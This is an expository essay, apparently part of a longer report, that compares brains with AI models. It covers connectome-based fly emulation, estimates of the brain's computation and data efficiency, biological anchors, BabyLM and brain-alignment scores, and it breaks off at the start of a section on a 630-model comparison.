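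Mapping costs have fallen from about $16,500 per neuron, in today's money, for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. The three-page summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) shows the cost heading towards $1 by 2030 and marks budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. At $100 per neuron, a mouse would cost $7 billion and a human $8.6 trillion, so those budgets would be enough only if the cost fell to about $14 per neuron for the mouse and $1.16 for the human. Expecting such a fall may be optimistic, because mammalian neurons are larger and more intricate than those of a young fish, and people need longer to correct the tracing.

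Even then, the money would pay only for a wiring map. According to the same summary, the main obstacle to better emulations is a lack of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. A single graphics processor can already simulate an insect's entire nervous system. But recordings of neural activity usually last minutes or hours, miss most individual spikes and come from animals whose heads are clamped in place. Researchers rarely have both recordings and a wiring map from the same animal. One group has filmed over 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva for about two hours and plans to publish that fish's wiring too.

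The imbalance is likely to get worse for mammals, because researchers can image dead tissue for years, while a living brain scatters light, moves and overheats. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and use that relationship to infer what they cannot measure in a mouse. They think emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars each. Nobody knows whether a relationship learned from flies and fish would hold in mammals.

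### The fly in detail

The fruit fly has come furthest, because biologists have its wiring and can switch most of its cell types on or off. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how far the wiring alone would take them. They simulated 127,400 neurons and gave every one the same electrical properties. Whenever neuron A fires, the voltage of neuron B changes by

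sign of A × number of synapses from A to B × *W*.

The sign is positive if A excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. Software had predicted from the microscope images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. *W* is the effect of a single synapse and has the same value throughout the brain. Between signals, each neuron's voltage leaks back towards its resting level. Suppose *W* is 0.25 millivolts and B fires at 7 millivolts above rest. If a neuron with 20 synapses onto B fires, it raises B's voltage by 5 millivolts, which is not enough to make B fire. If another neuron with 10 synapses onto B fires immediately afterwards, it adds 2.5 millivolts and B fires. If the second signal comes too late, too much of the first has leaked away and B does not fire.

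*W* was the only number Shiu and colleagues had to fit. They set it so that strongly stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons produced about 80% of the maximum response in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube. They then activated 106 other cell types, both in the simulation and, using light, in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and 10 did. Of the 95 that it predicted would not, 4 did.

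That is 95% accuracy, but most cell types do nothing to the feeding tube, so a model that always predicted "no movement" would have scored 87%. It is more impressive that 10 of the 11 types the model predicted would cause movement did so, when only 14 of the 106 types had any effect. Shiu and colleagues also shuffled the connection strengths at random. Sugar activated MN9 in all 100 simulations with the real wiring but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled wiring, which is strong evidence that the result depended on the map itself.

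The model missed a cell type that seems to work by releasing other neurons from inhibition. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibition alone has no effect. The model also missed a type whose effect appears to depend on neuropeptides. Judged by the minimum criteria, it uses real wiring and produces spikes, but it is weak on cell types. It contains about 91% of the 139,255 neurons in the finished map from FlyWire, the project that supplied the wiring, so it meets the 90% threshold but not the 95% one.

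A video that appeared in March 2026 shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, walking on and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company made the fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons and updates a brain model based on Shiu and colleagues' work. It then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain and moves a simulated body with 87 joints, which changes what the fly senses next.

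This closed loop is narrow. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but the demonstration relies on only two for steering, one for forward speed, and a few for grooming and feeding. The team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The leg movements come from separate controllers that the team had trained to imitate real flies. Eon Systems compares this to a driver who uses a car's wheel and pedals without controlling the engine. The virtual fly also has eyes, but the company calls their signals somewhat "decorative" because they barely affect the fly's behavior.

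The original announcement, which Human Progress carried, went further, crediting the behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill (2026) showed why such claims need a control experiment. They connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked like a real one, even though worms have no legs. Lifelike movement therefore does not show that the brain model is right, because a trained network can produce it from almost any sufficiently rich activity.

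The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga made the same criticism of Eon's fly in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, saying that a random network might have made it walk too. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, agreed that the model was not a full copy of a fly. The criticism is much stronger for walking than for feeding, because Shiu's earlier shuffling test shows that the wiring affects whether sugar triggers the feeding neuron, but no comparable test shows that it affects how the virtual fly moves its legs.

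In September 2026, Janelia Research Campus and Google published a better map, which shows the wiring of about 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of one male fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. Because the map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, a modeller can follow a command from the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles, instead of stopping at the neck and using a trained controller for the rest.

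Hobbyists soon posted videos of the virtual fly playing computer games, trading cryptocurrency and controlling robots. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not complete the loop from sensation to action. The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber was trained so heavily on one song that it failed on others, and it made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's own weights by backpropagation. Either method can solve the task whatever the wiring is, so people can learn little about flies from a success. Mineault considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

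*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist project, connects all 166,700 simulated neurons to a webcam and a small walking machine, and feeds the machine's motion back into the neurons for balance and leg position. Similar projects lacked this feedback. However, the signals may not play the same role in the model as they would in a fly, because the simulated neurons still have the same simple, uniform properties as those of Shiu and colleagues.

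### Why a copied brain may not learn

In Shiu and colleagues' model, the number of synapses between two neurons never changes, and neither does *W*, so repeated exposure to sugar doesn't change how the model responds to it. Real flies remember being rejected by a mate and losing a fight, and they copy the choices of other flies. Eon Systems acknowledges that its simulated fly largely lacks learning, along with hunger, hormones and other internal states.

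A modeller could add a learning rule, but the wiring map, a snapshot of a dead brain, does not show which one. To find the rule, researchers would have to watch the same synapses while an animal learns and record which ones change, which signals trigger the change, how large it is and how long it lasts. *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn* (Downes, 2026) reports a failed attempt to teach a fly connectome the video game Pong, and suggests that flies may be unable to learn it. The failure could equally be due to a missing learning rule or a poor choice of inputs, so it is weak evidence about real flies.

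Leaving out plasticity is tolerable in a fly emulation, because much of a fly's behaviour is inborn. A human emulation without plasticity would keep what the original person knew but could not form lasting memories or become an expert in anything new. Running it a thousand times faster would not fix that. Today's language models also have fixed weights during use, but their developers know how to train them further, while the builders of such an emulation would not know how to train it.

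### Copying compared with training

Emulating a brain doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but it does require data about that particular brain and knowledge of which biological details to include. Developers of neural networks need neither a brain's wiring nor a theory of intelligence, because gradient descent finds the connection strengths.

The two approaches can also be combined. Lappalainen and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues describe, built a network of about 45,000 neurons with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion in film clips. Training supplied the properties of neurons and synapses that the map lacked. The network reproduced known features of the fly's vision, including cells that respond to movement in particular directions, and it did much worse when the researchers scrambled the wiring or the signs of the synapses. For a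 well-understood function like motion detection, a training goal can replace some of the missing measurements, but it is harder to say what the goal should be for a whole mouse.

People who expect AI to surpass brains without copying them often compare it to an aeroplane. Engineers learned to fly without mapping a bird's muscles, and aeroplanes have wings but do not flap or have feathers. The comparison is a good reply to the argument that AI cannot match the brain because it is built differently, or because nobody can emulate a brain.

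The example of flight is much weaker as evidence that AI will succeed. The Wright brothers could measure the lift of a small wing in a wind tunnel before they built an aircraft. AI researchers have many tests of particular skills but no agreed equivalent of lift, so they cannot tell which features of the brain are necessary for intelligence. They don't know whether continual learning is, for example. The example of flight is also selective, since people choose it because engineers succeeded. By contrast, nobody has built a machine that does everything a living cell does, whether by copying a cell or by other means.

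Aeroplanes also surpassed birds only in some respects. An airliner is faster than any bird and carries far more, but it cannot land on a branch, find its own food or repair a wing. Passengers don't need it to do these things, but similar gaps would matter for superintelligence, which requires breadth. Taken literally, the analogy predicts machines that are far ahead of people at some things and behind at others.

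*State of Brain Emulation 2025* compares AI to cut glass, which sparkles like a diamond, and brain emulation to a lab-grown diamond, which is a real one. The comparison works if the purpose is to study brains or preserve a person. It fails as an argument about capability, because a system that outperforms people is superintelligent whatever it is made of. Only tests of performance can show whether an AI system does that.

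### What slow progress implies for AI

The slow progress of brain emulation is hardly any evidence against descendants of current AI methods, because it is held up by a lack of recordings of living brains, which developers of neural networks do not need. It is not evidence for those methods either. It mainly makes copying a human brain and then speeding it up a less promising route to superintelligence. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a human emulation project is at least about a decade away, would cost more than $10 billion and would need to be organised like CERN or the Human Genome Project. Chalmers's argument that emulation will be possible within centuries still holds, but it gives no reason to expect one soon.

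Slow progress in brain emulation matters more to anyone who thinks AI lacks something that only neuroscience can supply. Even then, AI developers would not need a complete emulation. If neuroscientists worked out how synapses change during learning in one small piece of cortex, developers could try the same rule in an artificial network straight away. One stated purpose of emulation research is to find evolution's solutions to hard computational problems. This suggests that a serious effort to emulate the human brain would probably produce brain-like AGI first, because researchers would discover the useful principles before they had collected all the data for an emulation.

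There is little sign of this so far. Mineault notes that the wiring behind the fly's eye looks like a convolutional network, which AI researchers already had. He adds that wiring determines most of what a fly does, while learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. So the fly, though the easiest animal to copy, may be a poor place to look for a powerful learning algorithm. It also follows that long recordings of animals as they learn would help more than additional maps of dead brains.

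So far, AI has helped brain emulation more than brain emulation has helped AI. In 2018, tracing a fly neuron took people an average of 11.2 hours. With AI software doing most of the tracing, the FlyWire project cut that to 19 minutes. AI could speed up emulation much further, especially correcting brain maps and fitting models, but it cannot replace measurements that nobody has made.

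## Computation and data used by brains and by models

Researchers can compare a brain with an AI model by measuring how much computation, electricity, connections and experience each uses. If the brain needs far more computation than today's models get, the models may be too small. If it needs far less, developers already have enough hardware, and the models fall short because of their methods or data.

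### How much computation a brain performs

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives a widely used estimate of how many floating-point operations (FLOP) per second would let a computer do any cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software. A floating-point operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His estimate is an amount that would be enough, and the minimum could be lower because a more efficient design than the brain's might need fewer operations.

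The method he trusts most counts signals between neurons:

operations per second = number of synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike.

In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he puts the number of synapses at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and the firing rate of a typical neuron at 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Each time a spike reaches a synapse, one operation is enough to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's total, but he allows up to 100 in case synapses do something more complicated. The low figures give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations per second, and the high ones give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷. Computing whether each neuron fires adds an amount in the same range, from 10¹¹ neurons at 100 to 1,000,000 operations per second each.

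Carlsmith assumes that the computation needed for learning fits within this range and that other signals, such as neuropeptides, add little to the total. Most of these signals are slower or less precise than spikes, so a computer could reproduce them with little computation even if the brain cannot do without them. His assumption is therefore compatible with the worm's many signals outside its mapped wiring.

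Another method scales up from a task that computers can already do. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, needs about 10⁹ operations to classify a photograph. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ operations per second. Suppose that fully matching human recognition would take 100 times as much, or 10¹², and that the brain devotes between 0.01% and 0.1% of its capacity to this task. The whole brain would then perform between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations per second. Carlsmith calls some of these inputs "very made-up", and other plausible choices give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Estimates that scale up from the retina vary more, from 10¹² to 10²⁰, depending on how much processing one thinks the retina does.

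Physics gives a rough upper limit on how much computation the brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. An ordinary FLOP erases at least one bit, so even an ideal conventional computer with the same power supply could do at most that many FLOP a second. The brain could exceed this limit if it computes in ways that erase few bits.

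Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

His best guess and the level he considers unlikely differ by a factor of a million. Much of this gap exists because neuroscientists can't measure how a neuron in a living brain turns its inputs into output. One group trained a deep network to imitate a single neuron in detail, and if every neuron needed such a network, the brain would need about 10²¹ operations per second. If much of that detail is noise, or many neurons duplicate each other's work, the true figure could be below 10¹³. Experts also disagree about whether to accept simple models of neurons until someone shows that they fail, or to assume that all the biological complexity matters until shown otherwise.

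Better recordings of the brain may not settle how much computation it performs. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated microprocessor and could not work out how it processed information, even though they could observe and alter any part of it. Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

### A lifetime of thinking and a training run

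A model's training takes far more computation than a single use of it. For one image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions, the ratio was about a billion to one. The fair comparison for a training run is therefore everything a brain does while it grows up and learns, not what it does in a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's best guess

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations.

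The largest known training run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to data from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI that Our World in Data reported in December 2026. That is about 940 times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, though the ratio depends heavily on which estimate of the brain's computation we use.

| Brain's operations per second | Total over 30 years | GPT-6 Astra's training, in lifetimes |
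|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 94,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 940 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 9 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.001 |

The figure for the model is uncertain too, because Epoch AI often has to infer training computation from leaks, hardware or test scores. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch's "confident" estimates may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" ones by a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones by a factor of 31. With an error of up to a factor of 31, the training computation for GPT-6 Astra could be anywhere from 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁸. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

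Some leading models needed much less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far less. At Carlsmith's best guess, that is under 100 lifetimes of brain computation. A comment on the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

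So unless the brain is near the top of Carlsmith's range, the biggest models have already used more computation than a person's brain does in 30 years. Some of their results in mathematics go beyond what people had achieved. Yet Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee when given real tasks from its staff's work. Models are trained on far more subjects and languages than any person learns, so only part of the 940 lifetimes of computation went into learning what one person knows.

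### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his work to forecast when developers could afford to train AI capable of transforming the economy. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, gives several rough estimates of the computation that training would need, each based on something in biology.

The lifetime anchor is the 10²⁴ operations calculated above. It assumes that developers will find a learning method about as efficient as a child's brain, and that they can reproduce whatever evolution built into that brain with little computation. The evolution anchor assumes that they will have to repeat evolution's search instead. Cotra estimated that roughly 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time, that an average nervous system did about 10⁴ operations per second, like a tiny worm's, and that about 10¹⁶ seconds had passed since the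 first neurons evolved. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ operations.

She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of about 5% and the evolution anchor about 10%. She gave most of the rest to estimates between the two. For these, she imagined a network that does as much computation per second as a brain and extrapolated from existing networks how much training it would need. Her median date was around 2050.

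GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, was trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, a third of the lifetime anchor. Google's PaLM passed the anchor in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations and was far from AGI. As Cotra had expected, a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of the time. This does not show that a better learning method would also need more.

The evolution anchor, at 10⁴¹ operations, is still about 10¹⁴ times larger than GPT-6 Astra's training run. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Even at that rate, it would take another 20 years to reach the anchor. Developers have produced expert-level skill in many fields with a tiny fraction of that computation, which suggests that they don't need to repeat evolution to get most individual abilities. This is weaker evidence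 about abilities that current models still lack.

Byrnes's guess is far below all of Cotra's anchors. He expects that something like one consumer gaming graphics card will be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. Such a card does about 10¹⁴ operations per second, so three years of training (10⁸ seconds) would take about 10²² operations. A brain would do that many in 30 years at the bottom of Carlsmith's main range. Byrnes bases his guess on his own theory of what the brain computes, and nobody can test the guess until someone builds a system that works that way.

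Hardware does not seem to be stopping anyone from trying to match the brain's learning efficiency. A modern AI chip can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, so 10²⁴ operations take about 700,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $1.4 million, so many companies and some universities could afford to run a learning method as efficient as the brain's if one were found.

### Synapses and watts

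Comparisons of size are less exact. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, or weights, while a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, about 570 to 5,700 times as many adjustable connections. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, finds this puzzling because GPT-3 did not seem to know or do less than a thousandth of what a person does, and its knowledge was broader than anyone's.

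Synapses and parameters are very different, however. A parameter is a single number, while a synapse is a small chemical machine whose effect depends on its recent activity. In GPT-3 every parameter contributed to every word, whereas most synapses are silent at any given moment. Neither count measures how much of the network is necessary. Engineers can shrink large networks considerably with little loss, and children who lose half of their brain to surgery early in life can recover surprisingly well.

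AI appears to compare badly with brains on energy use. According to Epoch AI, a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, enough for 55 million brains at 20 watts each. A brain uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ joules in 30 years, which the data centre would use in 18 seconds at full power.

A data centre's capacity can overstate the power that one model needs, because the same site may train several models and answer questions from millions of users. A single chip is a closer comparison with the brain. The New Carlisle data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so each H100's worth of computation takes about 1,600 watts, including cooling. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is also Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. On that basis the brain is about 80 times as efficient, but the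 ratio would be 8,000 if the brain did 10¹⁷ operations per second.

This kind of efficiency matters for a robot or a phone, and for how many AI systems a company can run. It has little bearing on whether superintelligence is possible, because 1,600 watts cost about 16 cents an hour at typical industrial prices. Even a machine that used 10,000 times the brain's power would use only $20 of electricity an hour.

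### Words heard and words read

The difference in data is harder to dismiss. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an opinion page on the website of Wellesley College's computer science department, works out a deliberately generous limit on what a child hears:

100 words a minute × 60 minutes × 12 hours × 365 days × 4 years ≈ 105 million words.

The page suggests that the real number is 10 to 100 times lower, which may be too low. In the 1990s the psychologists Hart and Risley extrapolated from recordings in American homes and estimated that children hear 13 million to 45 million words by age four, depending on the family.

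Leading American developers no longer publish the size of their training sets, but the Chinese company Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, released in 2025. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words. Qwen3 was therefore trained on about 260,000 times as many words as a child could hear in four years in even the most talkative household, and 600,000 to 2 million times as many as the children in Hart and Risley's study heard.

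These ratios exaggerate the difference in learning ability, because children and models learn different things. A four-year-old speaks one or two languages, while Qwen3 handles more than a hundred and can write software. It is more useful to ask how much language a model can learn from the number of words a child hears.

### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how well language models can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Alex Warstadt and the other organisers limit entrants to 100 million words of training text, roughly the most a child will have heard by age 13, or to 10 million in a smaller division. Much of the text they supply is transcribed speech, some of it addressed to children, and the rest includes children's books and simple encyclopedia articles.

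Many of the tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Other tests cover understanding, for example by having the model judge whether one sentence follows from another.

The 2023 winner, a modified version of a 2018 transformer called BERT, beat some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by presenting simple text before difficult text, but most gained little. The 2024 winner trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. No entry that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline. Scores rose strongly with the amount of computation a team used on its fixed supply of words.

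*AI Learning Efficiency* argues that the approach behind language models is "fundamentally incompatible" with learning language from only millions of words. BabyLM is good evidence against this claim for grammar, because its best entrants are transformers that learn by gradient descent. But the early winners trained on the same text hundreds of times, which no child does, and in 2025 the organisers set a limit of ten passes. The models also fall far short of a 13-year-old in everything except language tests. Models seem to need about as much text as a child gets to learn grammar, but leading models have so far needed vastly more to acquire their knowledge and reasoning.

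### Whether evolution or the senses make up the difference

Evolution may give a child the equivalent of pretraining, but the size of the genome limits how much it can provide. *AI Learning Efficiency* points out that the human genome holds about 700 megabytes, which have to describe the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. The weights of the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion parameters, take up more than ten times that space. Recording even one bit for each synapse in a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 12,500 gigabytes. Genes also cannot contain the vocabulary of any particular language, since a baby of any ancestry can grow up speaking Finnish.

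So evolution cannot have given the brain anything like a trained language model, but it could have supplied a very good way to learn. A few megabytes are plenty for a learning rule, a layout for the brain and some useful instincts, such as attention to faces and voices. The right inductive bias can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, as it does for convolutional networks. This version of the reply is consistent with the size of the genome, and it implies that what today's models lack is a better learning method. It also agrees with Byrnes's argument that the brain's algorithm must be compact.

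LeCun replies that words are only a small part of what children take in. He calculates roughly that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and if each carries one byte a second, the child has received 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. At about three bytes of text per token, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens come to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, so by this measure the child and the model have received about the same amount of data.

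Gwern objects that most of those bytes are redundant. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes and learns almost nothing from them. Engineers can usually compress an image into a few hundred or a few thousand tokens for an AI model. Adding images and sound to language models has also not changed how quickly they improve with more data, as it should have if sensory data explained how well humans learn.

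Blind people provide a more direct test of whether the quantity of sensory data is crucial, since blindness from birth removes nearly all of the bytes in LeCun's calculation. Blind children learn to speak with small delays at most, though they should be far behind if the quantity were crucial. Psychologists have found that they learn sensible meanings even for words such as "look" and "see". Deaf children whose parents sign to them learn sign language on much the same schedule as hearing children learn speech. Lasting language difficulties mostly affect deaf children who had no accessible language in their early years, so Gwern is too sweeping when he says that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks although their reasoning is often normal.

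These cases are strong evidence against the idea that the volume of sensory data explains how efficiently humans learn, but weaker evidence against the idea that interacting with the world explains it. A blind child still touches objects, moves around, asks questions and gets answers, and may learn more from a minute of that than from an hour of passive watching. Gwern doubts that interaction explains much either, since children left to choose will watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game almost at random. He also notes that training on robot data has not improved models at other tasks, while training on text has helped robots. But this evidence comes from current networks, and a different kind of learner might benefit more from having a body.

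### A scaled-up primate brain

Human brains may learn so well because they contain something that other animals' brains do not. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues looked for differences in the number of cells. They dissolved brains into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei from neurons, and counted samples under a microscope. They found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, as Carlsmith also reports, roughly as many other cells.

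Rodent species with larger brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, would weigh about 35 kilograms. In primates, the density of neurons is nearly the same in large brains as in small ones. A typical primate brain of human size should have about 93 billion neurons, which is close to the human number. In 2009 Herculano-Houzel described the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain.

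People who expect AI to improve with scale find this encouraging, and it supports them in one respect. A chimpanzee has about a third as many neurons as a person. If the basic design is the same, evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to a species that does physics largely by adding neurons to the same kind of brain.

However, cell counts cannot show that the circuits are the same. Small genetic changes might alter how neurons connect or how long they keep learning. Some of the difference in ability between chimpanzees and physicists also comes from accumulated knowledge rather than from differences between their brains.

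Animals with more neurons are not reliably more intelligent. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. One study counted 37 billion neurons in the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale, while the human cortex has about 16 billion. Ravens and parrots do impressive things with very small brains, which Gwern takes as a sign that the primate brain design is not especially efficient.

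The finding supports scaling only for a design that already learns as primates do. It cannot settle whether transformers learn this way, which is the point in dispute. However, it weakens the claim that human intelligence must depend on some component that only human brains have.

### Differences that nobody has explained

Gwern thinks that the data puzzle belongs with a larger set of differences between brains and networks. His list includes the following.

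- A language model needs trillions of words for pretraining, yet in narrow, like-for-like tests networks seem to learn from small amounts of data about as well as people or animals do.
- A large model can often recite a page that it saw once in training. People forget most of what they read and nearly all of their early childhood.
- Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was better than people at guessing the next word, but far worse at almost everything people use words for.
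- Tiny changes to an image, invisible to a person, still fool networks more than a decade after researchers discovered the problem.
- Larger networks learn more from each example, but the animals with the largest brains and greatest intelligence tend to have the longest childhoods.
- People need sleep and develop in spurts. Networks need nothing like sleep, and their training is mostly smooth.

Some of these comparisons are less puzzling than they look. To support the first, Gwern compares all the games that human professionals have ever played with the number that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, played against itself. But no single professional plays as many games as all professionals combined. An earlier version, AlphaGo Zero, needed about 5 million games of Go, while a person who played ten a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. Gwern's comparison makes sense only if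 each player learns from the experience of all the others, which players partly do through books and teachers.

Gwern's explanation is that memorising too much prevents a learner from finding general rules. Today's networks quickly settle on a mass of facts and shortcuts that predict their training data well. Brains have far more connections relative to the data they receive, and those connections keep changing, so brains forget the details and eventually arrive at simpler rules that work in new situations. He compares these networks to savants such as Kim Peek, who could memorise whole books but struggled to explain common proverbs.

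His main evidence from machines is "grokking". In the original experiment, a small network learned to do a simple kind of arithmetic. It soon memorised all its training examples but failed on new ones. Training continued long after there seemed to be nothing left to learn, with a penalty on large weights that worked against memorising. Eventually the network replaced its memorised answers with a general method and began to get the new examples right.

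Gwern proposes trying to produce the same change in a language model. Developers would train a network with at least 10 trillion parameters on only about 100 million words, the BabyLM limit, and repeatedly raise and lower the size of its learning steps to move it away from solutions based on memorization. He calls the idea speculative. Researchers have seen grokking mainly in small networks on artificial problems, and a large network trained this way might only memorize the 100 million words, at great expense. BabyLM's finding that extra computation helps when text is scarce is consistent with his theory, but also with several others.

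If he is right, a different way of training large neural networks would reduce the amount of data AI needs, and such a method would clearly count as a descendant of current ones. Testing this would not take an unusual amount of computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 100 passes over 100 million words with 10 trillion parameters would take about 8 × 10²³ operations, slightly less than Carlsmith's best guess for the computation a human brain does in 30 years.

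## Brain recordings compared with trained networks

Counts of operations and words cannshow whether a network processes information the way a brain does, so researchers give a person and a network the same pictures or sentences and compare their internal activity. They have found many similarities, even though most of these networks were not designed to imitate brain activity. Some researchers conclude that brains and networks converge on the same solutions. If they are right, that would encourage people who hope to reach human-level AI by extending current methods.

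### How a brain alignment score works

A brain alignment score, or brain score, measures how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies published since 2023, 22 of which used the same basic procedure.

Volunteers read, listen or watch while a scanner records their brains. All 25 studies used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. The researchers run the same material through a network and record the activity of its units. For each voxel, they then find the weights in a simple sum:

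predicted activity = *w*₁ × unit 1 + *w*₂ × unit 2 + …

They fit the weights on most of the material, usually with a penalty on large weights, because a network often has more units than there are sentences. Then they test the predictions on the material they held back:

brain score = correlation between predicted and recorded activity ÷ noise ceiling.

Suppose a network has two units, with fitted weights of 0.5 and 0.25. For three new sentences, unit 1's activity is 2, 2 and 4, and unit 2's is 0, 4 and 4. The predictions are the weighted sums, 1, 2 and 3. If the scanner recorded 2, 1 and 3, the correlation between the predictions and the recordings is 0.5.

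The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach. Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model of the brain would not reach 1. Researchers often estimate the ceiling by predicting one person's brain activity from other people's. If the ceiling is 0.8, the network in the example scores 0.5 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.63.

Real ceilings can be much lower. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) used a ceiling of 0.32, and the best model reached 0.65 of that ceiling, or a raw correlation of about 0.21. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the recordings.

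The fitted weights also give every network a lot of freedom to match the data. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* shows why this is a problem, using a task in which people pick the odd one out from a set of objects. The researchers generated artificial answers from each of 20 vision models in turn, then fitted all 20 models to those answers. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had produced them.

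### From monkey vision to human language

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared artificial neural networks with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing. Networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted the neurons' responses better. The best network accounted for about half of the explainable variation in those responses, although the researchers had trained it only to recognise objects. Its middle layers best matched an earlier stage of the monkeys' visual system.

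In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues made a similar comparison for language, using 43 models and three sets of human recordings. GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, had the highest score. In one dataset it reached the noise ceiling, accounting for 100% of the explainable variation. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to match the brain better, so Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the brain's language system may be optimising for prediction too.

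### Performance and alignment across 630 models

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, made a much larger comparison, using fMRI recordings of four people looking at thousands of photographs. They showed the photographs to 594 vision models and gave 36 language models a caption for each photograph.

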